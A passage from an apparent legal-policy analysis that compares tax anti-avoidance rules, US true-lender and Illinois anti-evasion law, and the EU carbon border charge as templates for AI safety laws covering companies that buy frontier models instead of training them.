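The dissenting judges thought the concentrate and the brands belonged together. Banco Chambers' *PepsiCo appeal dismissed in the High Court* (2025) quotes their point that without the brand rights Schweppes would have had "no interest in buying the concentrate". If so, a contract with a price for both is an obvious alternative.

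According to Allens' *High Court clarifies tax treatment of IP embedded royalties in PepsiCo case* (2025), all three judges in the first appeal would have found that PepsiCo had the forbidden tax purpose if there had been a tax benefit. A company can therefore win even if a court believes it wanted to avoid tax, as long as no taxed version of the deal was a reasonable alternative.

The Canadian court did not have this difficulty in *Deans Knight*. The company had real profits and had deducted old losses from them, so its tax bill without the deductions was easy to calculate.

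In Australia, the company has the burden of proving that an alternative was unreasonable, and pointing out flaws in the tax office's version is not enough. PepsiCo met that burden partly by relying on its long-standing business model, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia High Court backs PepsiCo in DPT case* (2025). In its formal response in March 2026, the tax office attributed the result to facts unique to PepsiCo, as EY (2026) reports, but accepted that the courts may need to clarify some technical points.

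One of those points is what happens when several alternatives are reasonable but only some would have been taxed. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the tax office thinks *PepsiCo* leaves room for more than one reasonable alternative. It contrasts this with *Commissioner of Taxation v Hicks* (2025), another case the tax office lost. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) read *Hicks* as suggesting that a taxpayer can win by identifying a single reasonable alternative without a tax benefit. The High Court has refused to hear an appeal in *Hicks*.

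### Would Buyer have trained the model itself?

An AI rule modelled on a GAAR would have the same problem, because Buyer has avoided a duty only if it would otherwise have done something that triggers one. The table shows what Buyer would have owed under SB 53 if it had not bought Maker's weights, assuming it has never trained a frontier model.

| What Buyer would have done instead | Would Buyer have owed the full duties? | Evidence |
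|---|---|---|
| Trained a similar model itself | Yes | A cancelled training run, reserved chips, newly hired researchers |
| Commissioned a model from another lab | Unclear | Quotes and draft specifications |
| Bought another small lab's finished model | No | A comparison of candidate models |
| Paid for access to a large lab's model | No | An existing API contract |
| Gone without a model | No | No budget or product plan for one |

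Only the first row clearly shows that Buyer avoided a duty. A company with money can nearly always choose the alternatives in the third and fourth rows, because several labs sell access to their models and others publish strong open-weight ones. If one reasonable alternative without a duty were enough, as *Hicks* suggests, Buyer would almost always win. If Buyer instead had to prove that training its own model was not a reasonable alternative, that might be difficult for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

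Buyer might also argue that it would never have trained a model because the safety duties would have made training too slow. Australian taxpayers used to win with a similar argument. In *RCI* (2011), the Full Federal Court accepted that the tax on the alternative transaction would have deterred the company from going ahead with it. Parliament amended the law in 2013 so that courts must ignore the tax consequences when deciding whether an alternative is reasonable. A comparable AI rule would need a similar provision, so that the question is what Buyer would have done if none of its options carried safety duties.

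Even then, what a company would otherwise have done is an awkward basis for a safety duty. A GAAR would treat a buyer that had just cancelled a training run as avoiding a duty, but not a buyer that had never planned one, even though their copies of the model are equally dangerous. Companies would also learn not to draw up training plans that a regulator could find.

### Britain's double reasonableness test

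A legislature can confine such a rule to extreme cases, as Britain did with the GAAR in its Finance Act 2013. In 2011 the barrister Graham Aaronson, who led a study commissioned by the government, had advised against a broad rule and proposed a narrower one aimed at abusive schemes.

The rule covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. They are abusive if entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even if a judge personally thinks a scheme is unreasonable, it is not abusive if other people could reasonably defend it.

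The Act lists circumstances to consider, including whether the results fit the policy of the tax provisions, whether the scheme involves contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), must prove the abuse. If an arrangement follows an established practice HMRC had accepted, that is evidence in the taxpayer's favour.

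HMRC must also ask an advisory panel for an opinion before it uses the rule against a scheme the panel has not already considered. Three panel members, none of them from HMRC, consider whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. Their opinion does not bind the courts, but the courts must take it into account, along with any HMRC guidance the panel has approved. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel sided with HMRC against a company that had used gold bullion to reward employees without paying the usual employment taxes.

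This safeguard addresses much of Côté's concern about certainty but weakens the rule. Buyer's purchase of a finished model would easily pass, since companies such as Anysphere already build products on other labs' models for ordinary commercial reasons. The shell lab with no staff would probably fail, because creating a company only to sign as the developer is a contrived step. An advisory panel might suit AI law well, because a judge is unlikely to know whether it is normal for a lab to sell every copy of its best model.

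### Why a tax rule cannot simply be copied

A GAAR works by correcting the amount of tax owed. Canada's rule defines a tax benefit mainly as a reduction, avoidance or deferral of an amount payable, or an increase in a refund. If the rule applies, the government may disallow a deduction, move income from one person to another or recharacterise a payment, and then recalculate the tax. In *Deans Knight*, disallowing the deductions was enough to correct the tax.

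AI safety duties involve no bill to recalculate, so cancelling Buyer's advantage would mean requiring it to do something, such as test the model, publish a framework, secure the weights or report incidents. The rule would have to specify which of these tasks Buyer takes on, when it must start and what happens to Maker's own duties. A GAAR doesn't need such provisions because the rest of the tax code already sets out how to pay a corrected bill.

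Delay also causes less harm in tax cases than it would under AI safety rules. Matco signed its contract in 2008, and the Supreme Court gave its judgment in 2023. The government still got its money because the company had paid in advance, and interest can compensate for late payment. Once a model is released, it is too late for pre-release testing. If a ruling on Buyer's purchase took as long, Buyer would probably have retired the model by then.

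One part of the Canadian rule, which lets the government allocate an income, loss "or other amount" to any person, comes closer to what an AI law needs. An AI law could similarly treat Maker's 3 × 10^26 training operations as Buyer's own. If it also treated Buyer as having trained the model, SB 53's revenue test would make Buyer a large frontier developer. But Buyer would still lack the training records, and Maker would have no duty to hand them over.

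## Lenders that buy finished loans from banks: the true-lender test and Illinois's anti-evasion clause

Consumer lenders in the United States often buy loans from banks that don't have to follow the interest caps in borrowers' states. Most states cap the interest on consumer loans, but federal law lets a bank charge borrowers in any state the rate that its home state allows. Utah and South Dakota have no cap, so banks based there can charge any rate. A lender that isn't a bank has no such exemption, but it can benefit from a bank's by finding the customers, having a Utah bank make the loans, and buying them within days. Critics call this arrangement "rent-a-bank".

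Mainstream online lending works similarly. *How Does Legal Enforceability Affect Consumer Lending* (Honigsberg, Jackson and Squire, 2017) describes platforms that grade each applicant and let investors choose which loans to fund. An affiliated bank then issues the loan and promptly transfers it to the investors. Three large platforms arranged more than $12 billion of loans in 2015.

The bank is in Maker's position, and the lender that buys its loans is in Buyer's. A state interest-rate cap applies to whoever makes the loan, much as SB 53 applies to whoever trains the model. The lender argues that it only bought a finished product.

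The parallel is imperfect. The bank's exemption comes from Congress, so a state cannot repeal it, whereas Maker owes light duties only because California's legislature set a revenue limit, which it could change. A court can also examine thousands of similar loans and see that a lender bought every one on the same terms, but Buyer may buy only one model in three years. And the lender has usually agreed to buy the loans before the bank makes them, so the deal is closer to commissioning training than to buying a finished model.

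### Who put money at risk?

CashCall, a California lender, decided in 2006 to expand into other states. It did not apply for licences there because many states' interest-rate caps would have made its loans unprofitable. Instead, it paid two banks to make loans that it then bought, until the banks withdrew under pressure from a federal regulator. CashCall replaced them with Western Sky, a company owned by a member of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe. Its loan contracts provided that only tribal law applied. One of its products was a $700 loan at an annual rate of 318.52%. If the balance stayed at $700 for a year, the interest would be about $2,230, compared with $252 under a 36% cap.

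CashCall kept enough money in a reserve account to fund two days of loans, and Western Sky lent from that account. CashCall bought every loan at least three days after it was made, before the borrower had paid anything. It paid the amount lent plus 5.145%, and Western Sky paid back 2.02% for services. Western Sky therefore earned roughly $80 on a $2,600 loan whether or not the borrower repaid. CashCall also promised to cover Western Sky's fines and legal costs.

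The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sued CashCall. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. CashCall, Inc* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that CashCall was the "true lender". The court asked which party had the predominant economic interest in the loans, and gave most weight to whether Western Sky had ever risked its own money. It quoted an earlier appeal ruling that "a lender is one who puts money at risk." It then applied the laws of the borrowers' home states and found the loans void or uncollectible in most of the 16 states at issue. The CFPB (2016) had also invoked the step-transaction doctrine in its brief, but the court relied only on the economic test.

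Western Sky had over 100 employees on the reservation, who reviewed and approved loans. Maker also has staff and does real work, but *CashCall* suggests that this would not be enough to make Maker the developer if Buyer carried all the risk. But if Maker had trained the model with its investors' money before Buyer first contacted it, Buyer carried none of the training risk.

### Courts that go by the name on the contract

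Less than a month after the *CashCall* ruling, a California federal court took the opposite approach in *Beechum v. Navient Solutions*. Students had borrowed from Stillwater National Bank, which sold the loans to companies that charged more than California's 10% cap. California exempts loans made by national banks from the cap, but the students argued that the companies were the real lenders. The court considered only the face of the transaction, where the bank was the lender, and dismissed the case. Orrick's *Rejecting "True Lender" Arguments, California District Court Dismisses Claims* (2016) contrasts the two rulings.

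Other courts have since ruled the same way. The law firm Chapman describes a case in which the plaintiffs could cite no binding authority for the true-lender test, and the court relied on documents that named a national bank as the lender. In January 2023, a federal court in Texas dismissed a class action that accused a financial technology company of renting a bank, according to Shah, Dhaliwal and Davidson in *FinTech Prevails in Texas "True Lender" Challenge*. One difference is that Western Sky had no bank charter, so federal banking law did not protect its loans. This difference cannot explain every case, because courts in West Virginia had applied the economic test to CashCall's earlier deal with a bank.

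The industry wanted certainty about who counts as the true lender. Covington's *Preemption of State Interest Rate Limitations* (2020) recounts that the Treasury had asked Congress to confirm that the bank is the true lender in such partnerships, and that a 2017 House bill to do so had not become law. In October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a rule instead. Under the rule, a bank made a loan if, on the day of the loan, the agreement named it as the lender or it funded the loan. Congress repealed the rule in June 2021 under the Congressional Review Act, which also bars the OCC from reissuing it in substantially the same form without new legislation. Congress did not replace the test, so courts still disagree about which one to apply.

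A similar rule for models would be easy to apply, since Buyer would know its legal position on the day it signed. But it would make the duties very easy to avoid, because Buyer could have a shell lab sign as the developer.

### The Illinois clause, rewritten for models

Illinois wrote its own test into law in March 2021. The Illinois General Assembly's *Predatory Loan Prevention Act* (2021) caps the annual rate on consumer loans at 36%, including most fees, and exempts banks. Under the Act, a bank's partner counts as the lender if any one of the last three rules in the table applies.

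| Illinois rule | The same rule for models |
|---|---|
| Nobody may use a device, subterfuge or pretence to evade the Act | Nobody may use a device, subterfuge or pretence to evade a frontier developer's duties |
| A company is the lender if it has or acquires, even indirectly, the predominant economic interest in the loan | A company is the developer if it has or acquires, even indirectly, the predominant economic interest in the model |
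| A company is the lender if it markets or arranges the loan and has a right or duty to buy it, or a right of first refusal | A company is the developer if it funds or arranges the training and has a right or duty to buy the weights, or a right of first refusal |
| A company is the lender if the circumstances as a whole show that it is, and that the parties structured the deal to evade the Act | A company is the developer if the circumstances as a whole show that it is, and that the parties structured the deal to evade the duties |

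The ban on devices would cover the shell lab but not an ordinary purchase of model weights, because in that purchase the parties disguise nothing. Illinois also names specific tricks, such as disguising a loan as a sale and leaseback of the borrower's property. A legislature could likewise name shell developers and training runs split among subsidiaries.

The economic-interest rule would cover a purchase of finished weights because it uses the word "acquires". In *CashCall*, the court asked who bore the risk of the loans, and in a weights purchase Maker bore the risk of the training. Under the Illinois wording, though, acquiring the main interest afterwards is enough. If Buyer pays $300 million for every right in Maker's finished model, it becomes the developer, and a regulator need not prove that Buyer meant to avoid anything. With an exclusive licence, the result would depend on how the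 two split the revenue. Buyer would probably be the developer if it kept 80 cents of each dollar of sales, but not if it paid 60 cents to Maker.

The rule works less well for models than for loans because weights are easy to copy. If Maker sells three companies equal rights to use its weights, each can run the whole model, yet none has the predominant interest. Three investors who each buy a third of a loan receive only a third of the payments each. A model is also harder to value, because its value depends on products that nobody has sold yet, while a loan's value is fairly easy to calculate from its payments.

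The rule on rights to buy is the most useful for identifying disguised commissioned training. The step-transaction tests gave conflicting results for the deal in which Buyer lends Maker money for computing and takes an option on the weights. Under the Illinois rule, Buyer is the developer because it funded the training and holds an option.

The same rule would cover some companies that legislators may not have in mind, such as a cloud provider that gives Maker cheap computing in return for first refusal on a sale of Maker's models. The provider would become the developer even if it never received the weights. A legislature could avoid this by starting the duties only when the company obtains the weights or begins to offer the model.

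For the last rule, Illinois lists three signs that a bank's partner is really the lender. The first is that the partner protects the bank from costs or risks, as CashCall protected Western Sky. Sellers of model weights normally protect the purchaser, so a promise by Buyer to pay Maker's fines under a safety law would suggest that Buyer is the real developer. The second is that the partner designs, controls or operates the lending programme, which resembles the evidence courts used in the manufacturing cases. The third is that the partner lends directly in other states. The equivalent is a Buyer that trains its own frontier models elsewhere, but this sign would add little to SB 53, which already covers such a company.

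Illinois has a simpler provision that defines "lender" to include anyone who buys "a whole or partial interest in a loan". An AI law could similarly define "developer" to include anyone who buys a frontier model, with no inquiry into risk or purpose. Like New York's dropped transfer clause, this definition would need a size test for the buyer.

The penalty would need more rewriting. A loan that breaks the Illinois Act is void, and nobody may collect even the principal, so an investor has a strong reason to check a loan before buying it. Voiding the contract between Buyer and Maker would not make the model safer, and Buyer might still have a copy of the file. The nearest equivalent is to bar Buyer from offering the model until Buyer has carried out the duties.

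### Lending in Illinois after the clause

Consumer advocates say high-cost lending has continued in Illinois. Woodstock Institute's *Illinois's Predatory Loan Prevention Act* (2026) argues that OppFi, a Chicago company that lends through out-of-state banks, probably violates the clause. The institute campaigned for the cap, and its claim is an allegation, not a court finding.

In *Morgan v. Silver Financial*, an arbitrator ruled for a Utah online lender in a dispute over a loan at 482% interest, and an Illinois appeals court upheld the decision in February 2025. Woodstock Institute's *Illinois Appellate Court Upholds Another Evasion of State Interest Rate Cap* (2025) quotes a consumer lawyer's warning that a lender may now need only a private mailbox in a state without an interest rate cap. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to hear the case that September, according to Woodstock Institute's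 *The Internet Becomes More Like the Wild West for Illinois Consumers* (2025).

American courts overturn arbitrators' decisions only on narrow grounds, so the outcome is weak evidence of what the clause means, but it does show the problem with relying on borrowers to enforce it. Under the Act, the state regulator can also order a lender to stop and can fine it up to $10,000 per violation, and a borrower's agreement to arbitrate does not bind the regulator. AI safety laws depend less on customers' lawsuits, since attorneys general enforce the main duties in California and New York.

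### Colorado's attempt to remove the exemption

Illinois regulates the bank's partner, not the bank, whereas Colorado tried to narrow the bank's exemption. A 1980 federal law lets state-chartered banks charge their home state's interest rates, but it also lets a state opt out for "loans made in such State". Colorado opted out in 2023. Trade groups sued, arguing that a bank makes a loan where it does its work, so the opt-out could not cover a Utah bank.

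On November 10, 2025, a Tenth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Colorado. It was the first appeals court to decide the question, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *National Association of Industrial Bankers v. Weiser* (2025). The full court vacated that ruling in April 2026 and agreed to rehear the case, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Tenth Circuit Grants En Banc Rehearing in Colorado DIDMCA Opt-Out Case* (2026). In its order, the court asked the parties whether the phrase covers a loan when only the borrower is in the state.

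Two federal bank regulators, 20 state attorneys general and 50 state bankers' associations filed briefs supporting the trade groups. Berry reports in *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps* (2026) that the judges sounded sceptical of Colorado's position at the August 18 hearing. Colorado cannot enforce its caps against the banks while the case is pending. A decision is expected in the first half of 2027, according to American Banker's *Appeals court vacates Colorado 'rent-a-bank' ban on rates*.

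Oregon has also passed an opt-out law. Trade groups sued the state over it on June 15 (Sanneh, *Banks, fintechs sue Oregon over interest rate opt-out law*, 2026), and banking associations filed a brief supporting them in July (PYMNTS, *Banking Associations Unite to Fight Oregon Rate Cap Law*, 2026).

The dispute in Colorado is over the word "made", and a state law that covered only models "trained" in the state could lead to the same dispute, because a maker could train a model on chips in one state with staff in another. A duty that starts when a company offers a model to people in the state avoids the question of where it was trained, as the EU's market-based trigger does. Congress could still override such a duty, and the FRONTIER bill might do so.

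### What these rules cost

The closest thing in lending law to a transfer clause is a court ruling. Saliha Madden, a New Yorker, defaulted on a credit card issued by a national bank. The bank sold the debt to Midland Funding, a debt collector, which demanded 27% interest, above New York's limit. In *Madden v. Midland Funding* (2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the bank's exemption from that limit did not pass to Midland. The court did not need to decide who the true lender was. Under a similar rule for models, Maker's light duties would not pass to Buyer with the weights. The rule would work only if the law also gave Buyer duties of its own, triggered by an act such as offering the model for sale.

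The ruling surprised lenders and applied in only three states, which made it a good natural experiment. Honigsberg and colleagues obtained data from three online platforms on almost 950,000 loans issued in 2015. They compared loans in New York and Connecticut, where usurious loans are void, with loans outside the Second Circuit and, separately, with loans in states that have no interest-rate cap.

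Before the ruling, the platforms had made hundreds of loans in New York and Connecticut to borrowers with credit scores below 640. After July 2015 they made none, although similar borrowers elsewhere still got loans. The Mercatus Center, citing the same researchers, reports that loans to borrowers with scores below 625 fell 52% from 2014 in the affected states and rose 124% in others. Honigsberg and colleagues found no sign that borrowers stopped paying because their debts might be void. Investors paid noticeably less for loans that were already late, but hardly less for loans in good standing.

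The study covers only the months when nobody knew whether the ruling would survive, so it measures the effect of legal uncertainty more than the effect of a settled rule. In 2020, federal bank regulators adopted rules under which a loan that is lawful when a bank makes it stays lawful after a sale. The rules did not settle who the true lender is.

*Credit for me but not for thee* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) compared instalment loans in Illinois with those in Missouri, which has no cap, for two quarters before the Illinois law and two after. It also compared borrowers with weak and strong credit within each state. The cap reduced the number of loans to borrowers with the weakest credit by 38% and raised the average size of those loans by 35%, because small loans are unprofitable at 36%. Loans to borrowers with strong credit rose by 16%.

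Bolen and colleagues got their credit data through a lenders' trade association. Another industry group surveyed former customers of four lenders that had left Illinois, and most said they lacked other sources of credit. Credit Slips' *Impact of the Illinois Predatory Loan Prevention Act* (2023), a reply to an earlier draft of Bolen and colleagues' paper, objects that lenders ran the survey and that the 699 respondents had not necessarily taken out instalment loans. The group had emailed about 38,860 people, so fewer than one in fifty seem to have answered.

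Researchers at the New York Fed, who have no such ties, found a similar fall in credit. *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) covers Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota, using a 5% sample of households with credit records. Five quarters after a cap, the tenth of borrowers with the lowest credit scores owed about $2,000 less than similar borrowers in states without a cap, but they were no less likely to be seriously behind on their payments.

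The Woodstock Institute's *The PLPA Is Still Working; But the Predatory Lenders Strike Back!* replies that Illinois had 518 licensed payday loan stores in 2011 and now has none, while consumer lending has stayed robust. This does not contradict the studies, because total lending could stay robust even if the riskiest borrowers got less credit. Credit records also omit most payday loans, so neither study can show how many borrowers avoided a loan at 300% interest.

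None of the research separates the effect of the Illinois anti-evasion clause from the effect of the rate cap. Bolen and colleagues report that banks made only 1,746 more loans to the weakest borrowers in the half-year after the law, while finance companies made 20,797 fewer. If lenders had quickly switched to buying loans from banks, the banks' figure might have jumped. But the records may not show which company was behind a loan, so this is weak evidence that the clause worked.

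The lost credit comes mainly from capping prices, and an AI safety duty does not limit what Buyer can charge. A framework and risk assessments would cost Buyer little compared with a $300 million purchase. The effect of uncertainty is more likely to carry over to AI rules. If Buyer could not tell whether a vague clause applied, it might offer Maker less or buy from a large lab instead, and small labs hoping to sell their models would bear much of the loss.

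## Carbon charges on imported goods: making the buyer answer for an uncovered producer

Courts argued over who really made a loan or a sun visor because the duty fell on the maker. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) avoids that question by charging the importer for the emissions released in making the goods, whoever made them.

Under the EU's Emissions Trading System, steelmakers in the EU must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A mill in a country without a carbon price has no such cost and can undercut them. If customers switch to the foreign mill, the emissions move abroad instead of falling, which the EU calls carbon leakage. The foreign mill corresponds to Maker and the importer to Buyer.

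The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) covers imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions, and the charge has applied since January 2026. Anyone importing more than a small quantity needs an authorisation, and customs officers must refuse their goods without one. By 30 September each year, the importer declares the emissions "embedded" in the previous year's goods, meaning those released in producing them, and surrenders one certificate per tonne of emissions. The certificate price follows that of EU allowances, and the importer can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad.

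The importer is liable for the carbon charge, and the foreign mill owes nothing. The mill may register its plant with the European Commission and share its emissions figures, but if those figures are wrong, the importer must still surrender the missing certificates and pay a penalty, which the authorities may reduce. An importer based outside the EU has to act through a customs representative, who takes on all of the importer's obligations. Under the AI Act, a foreign provider's representative has much lighter obligations.

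### A shipment without emissions data

An importer can declare a mill's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them, normally by visiting the plant. Otherwise it must use a default value, which is the average for that product in the exporting country plus a mark-up. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* (2025) puts the mark-up at 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. If a country has no reliable data, the default comes from the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product.

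The charge also accounts for the free allowances that EU steelmakers still receive. The importer subtracts a benchmark for the product, multiplied by a factor that starts at 97.5% in 2026 and falls to 77.5% in 2029. *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, published by EUROMETAL, the European steel distributors' association, sets out the full formula.

Suppose an importer bought 1,000 tonnes of steel in the first quarter of 2026, when a certificate cost €75.36 according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* (2026). In this invented example, the exporting country's average is 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the benchmark is 1.3, no carbon price applies abroad, and the mill supplies no data.

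- The default value is 2.0 plus 10%, or 2.2 tonnes.
- The reduction for free allowances is 1.3 × 0.975, or about 1.27 tonnes.
- The importer pays for the remaining 0.93 tonnes, which costs about €70 per tonne of steel.

The table compares this with two mills that supply verified figures. It uses one benchmark throughout, although the real rules have separate benchmarks for actual and default values.

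| What the importer declares | Emissions per tonne of steel | Charge on 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Default value | 2.2 tonnes | €70,300 |
| Verified figure from a cleaner mill | 1.6 tonnes | €25,100 |
| Verified figure from a dirtier mill | 2.5 tonnes | €92,900 |

The cleaner mill has a good reason to disclose its figures, because they save the customer about €45,000. The dirtier mill does better by withholding its figures, though the rising mark-up reduces this advantage. At 30%, the default would be 2.6 tonnes, and even the dirtier mill would gain by disclosing. If the default were set at the worst known value, no mill would gain by withholding its figures, but importers whose suppliers cannot afford a verifier would be overcharged.

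The rules do assume the worst in one case, when a producer cannot say which country an input came from. The default is then the value for the country with the highest emissions for that input, according to the text on the Norwegian legal site Europalov. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* quotes the reason, which is that a producer using an input from a high-emission country could otherwise claim not to know its origin.

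### Importing the machine instead of the steel

An importer can avoid the charge on steel by importing something made of it. Suppose a machine contains one tonne of the steel in the example. A factory in the EU that imports the steel pays about €70. A foreign factory can use the same steel and ship the finished machine to the EU without any charge, unless the machine is on the Regulation's list. The list includes simple products such as screws, tubes and tanks, but leaves out most manufactured goods. The foreign factory's advantage will grow as free allowances disappear, because without any reduction for them the charge on that tonne would be about €166.

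The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would extend the charge to goods made largely of steel and aluminium. VATupdate's *INTA reviews EU proposal to extend CBAM to downstream goods* (2026) puts the original list at about 180 products. The Commission argued that EU manufacturers face rising costs that foreign competitors escape, because their EU suppliers are losing free allowances and the metal they import carries the border charge.

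The Commission selected products by how heavily companies trade them, how large the carbon cost is compared with the value the manufacturer adds, and how much their production emits. It rejected a longer list because the environmental benefit would have been similar and the cost much higher. It expected the extension to raise about €0.58 billion a year by 2030 and to cover another 3,800 to 3,900 small and medium-sized importers, about half of those newly covered.

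The Commission proposed dropping the mark-up on default values for some complex goods. The makers of these goods buy parts through long supply chains, so an importer would struggle to get verified figures from every supplier. A harsh default encourages disclosure only if the buyer can realistically get the information.

The proposal would also count the emissions from making factory offcuts. The existing rules treat offcuts as having no emissions, so a mill that melts them down can declare a low figure for its new steel. The Commission's AI guidelines leave a similar gap when they omit the compute used to train a teacher model from a distilled model's total.

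EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on December 1, 2026. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that it covers 417 products from January 2028. To qualify, a product must meet three tests:

- carbon makes up at least 5% of its cost
- imports make up at least 10% of its EU market
- its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide

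The annual value of the imports covered would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026) reports that the list is closer to the Parliament's broader version. The safeguard allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", according to *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (Reuters, 2026). The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, must still formally adopt the agreement.

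Even if they do so quickly, finished goods will have escaped the charge for its first two years. In AI, several generations of models could pass through a similar gap in that time.

### Altered goods and split shipments

Article 27 of the Regulation defines circumvention as a change in the pattern of trade caused by a practice with "insufficient due cause or economic justification" other than avoiding the Regulation's duties. One example is altering a product slightly so that it falls under an unlisted customs code, unless the change affects its essential characteristics. The 2025 proposal adds artificially adjusting supply chains to get lower default values. This might cover a company that moves one production step to a country with a lower average only to reduce the charge.

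A competitor or an environmental group can bring evidence to the Commission, which must finish any investigation within nine months. If the Commission finds an established pattern of slight alterations, it can add the altered product to the list. The addition applies to every importer of that product, whereas a general anti-avoidance rule corrects one taxpayer's bill. California's legislators removed a comparable power from SB 53 before passing it.

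The definition itself would rarely apply to Buyer. One purchase of a model is not a pattern of trade. A regulator might find a pattern if several large companies cancelled training runs soon after a law took effect and bought models from small labs. But each could probably show that its purchase was cheaper or quicker than training, which is an economic justification.

The rule against splitting imports is easier to transfer. An importer owes nothing if its covered goods weigh no more than 50 tonnes in total in a calendar year, though electricity and hydrogen are never exempt. If it exceeds 50 tonnes, it owes the charge on all the covered goods it imported that year. The exemption frees around 182,000 importers, and the Commission must check every year that exempt importers account for no more than 1% of emissions. AI laws have no such check on their thresholds, and nobody has the figure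 for total AI risk that one would require.

The 50-tonne limit applies to each importer, so a group that needs 120 tonnes could divide the order among three subsidiaries. Under Article 25a, the authorities must disregard such an arrangement if escaping the limit was one of its main purposes and it has no valid commercial reason. The penalty can be three to five times the normal one. If each subsidiary runs its own factory and buys its own steel, each keeps its own 50-tonne limit. A similar provision in the EU AI Act would help if Buyer divided its further training among three subsidiaries to keep each below the one-third threshold.

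Authorities can check an importer's claims against customs records, and the Commission sends them a list of importers that have passed 90% of the limit. Nobody keeps an equivalent independent record of training operations.

### The same rule for a purchased model

An AI law could place its duties on the first company to offer a model, or a product built on it, to people in the jurisdiction. If Maker had tested the model and documented the results, Buyer could rely on that work, as an importer relies on a mill's verified emissions figures. Otherwise, Buyer would have to do the work itself or accept a default. Buyer would owe these duties even though it had trained nothing and Maker was too small to owe them.

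The EU's one-third test for further training already has a default of this kind, because the limit falls sharply if Buyer does not know how much computing power Maker used. The table shows how a legislature could extend the idea.

| What Maker will not disclose | What the law assumes | What Buyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| The number of training operations | More than 10^26 | Treat the model as a frontier model |
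| The results of tests for dangerous abilities | The model has those abilities | Apply the strictest safeguards, or run the tests itself |
| Whether the model trained on another model's answers | It did, and the other model was a frontier model | Follow any rules for distilled frontier models |

These defaults are set at the worst case because an average would be a poor estimate for any one AI model. Many mills make steel by a few known processes, so a national average is a reasonable estimate for any one mill. There are far fewer frontier models, and two models trained with the same amount of computing may differ greatly in what they can do. A worst-case default would be hard on a small lab that kept poor records, and it would need an exemption for small users, such as a student who puts an open-weight model on a website.

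An importer can pay the carbon charge and bring in the dirty steel, which is acceptable because the climate responds to total emissions and the charge gives everyone a reason to reduce them. Paying a fee would not make Buyer's model safer, so the default in an AI rule also has to require precautions.

Customs officers can stop steel at the border, but nobody inspects downloads, so a duty that began when the weights entered the country would be almost impossible to enforce. Offering a product to the public is a better trigger because it is visible, although it would miss a Buyer that used the model only internally.

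### What the finished model cannot show

A verifier cannot tell from a coil of steel how much carbon the mill released, so the verifier checks the mill's records. For basic goods, the verifier divides the emissions from making the product by the tonnes produced and assigns each tonne the same share.

Testing a model is harder. If Buyer holds the weights, it can prompt the model freely and retrain a copy to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. But it cannot see which data Maker used, how earlier versions behaved, or which faults Maker's staff noticed and trained away. A high score on a safety test means little if the test questions were in the training data. Buyer therefore needs Maker's training record as well as the model. An adverse default gives Buyer a reason to demand that record before paying, when Maker has the most to gain by agreeing.

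In an output purchase, Buyer has only the answers. Suppose Maker's model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 ordinary prompts. After 1,000 answers, Buyer has only about a 10% chance of having seen a dangerous one, and it would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance. Even then, Buyer would not know how the model responds to someone deliberately trying to get past its safeguards.

Dividing Maker's training among its answers would not help either. If Maker sold 10^15 tokens over the model's life, each token's share of the training would be 3 × 10^11 operations. That share would fall as Maker sold more tokens, although the model would be no safer. Emissions add up tonne by tonne, but one answer that helps someone build a weapon could do more harm than all the others combined.

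Among goods subject to carbon charges, electricity is most like a purchased AI answer, because an importer cannot tell from the current which power station produced it. The Regulation normally applies a default emissions figure based on the exporting country's fossil-fuel generation. To use a lower figure, the importer needs a contract with a particular producer and must meet several other conditions. The European Commission found these conditions very difficult to meet, and the default overstated emissions from countries with clean power. Its proposal would base the default on all sources of electricity and relax the conditions.

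An AI law could similarly let Buyer replace a default with a contract that names the model version behind the answers and requires Maker to keep logs. Without the logs, Maker could switch models and Buyer might never notice. Few customers could negotiate such terms, so the duty would make most sense above a certain volume, like the 50-tonne limit. A company that buys a trillion tokens to distil a new model could reasonably ask for the teacher's test results, unlike one that buys a single translation.

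The Commission did not consider extending the charge to goods made with electricity, because nearly everything is made with it and working out each product's share would not be feasible. A duty that covered all the software, reports and designs made with a model's answers would have the same problem.

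## Drafting choices compared, with a model clause tested on six deals

Under the EU's carbon charge the buyer carries the duty by design. The table compares that approach with the other seven cases.

| Case | What triggers the duty | Who carries it after a purchase | Does purpose matter? | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill | Training a frontier model, or initiating its training | Maker at most, unless Buyer has trained a frontier model itself | No | The regulator, that the company trained one |
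| RAISE Act | The same; the dropped text added a purchase of every right | Maker at most; under the dropped text, Buyer | No | The attorney general, as above |
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Usually Maker; Buyer if it commissioned or heavily retrained the model | Only under the general principle against abuse of law | The Commission, helped by a presumption above 10^25 operations |
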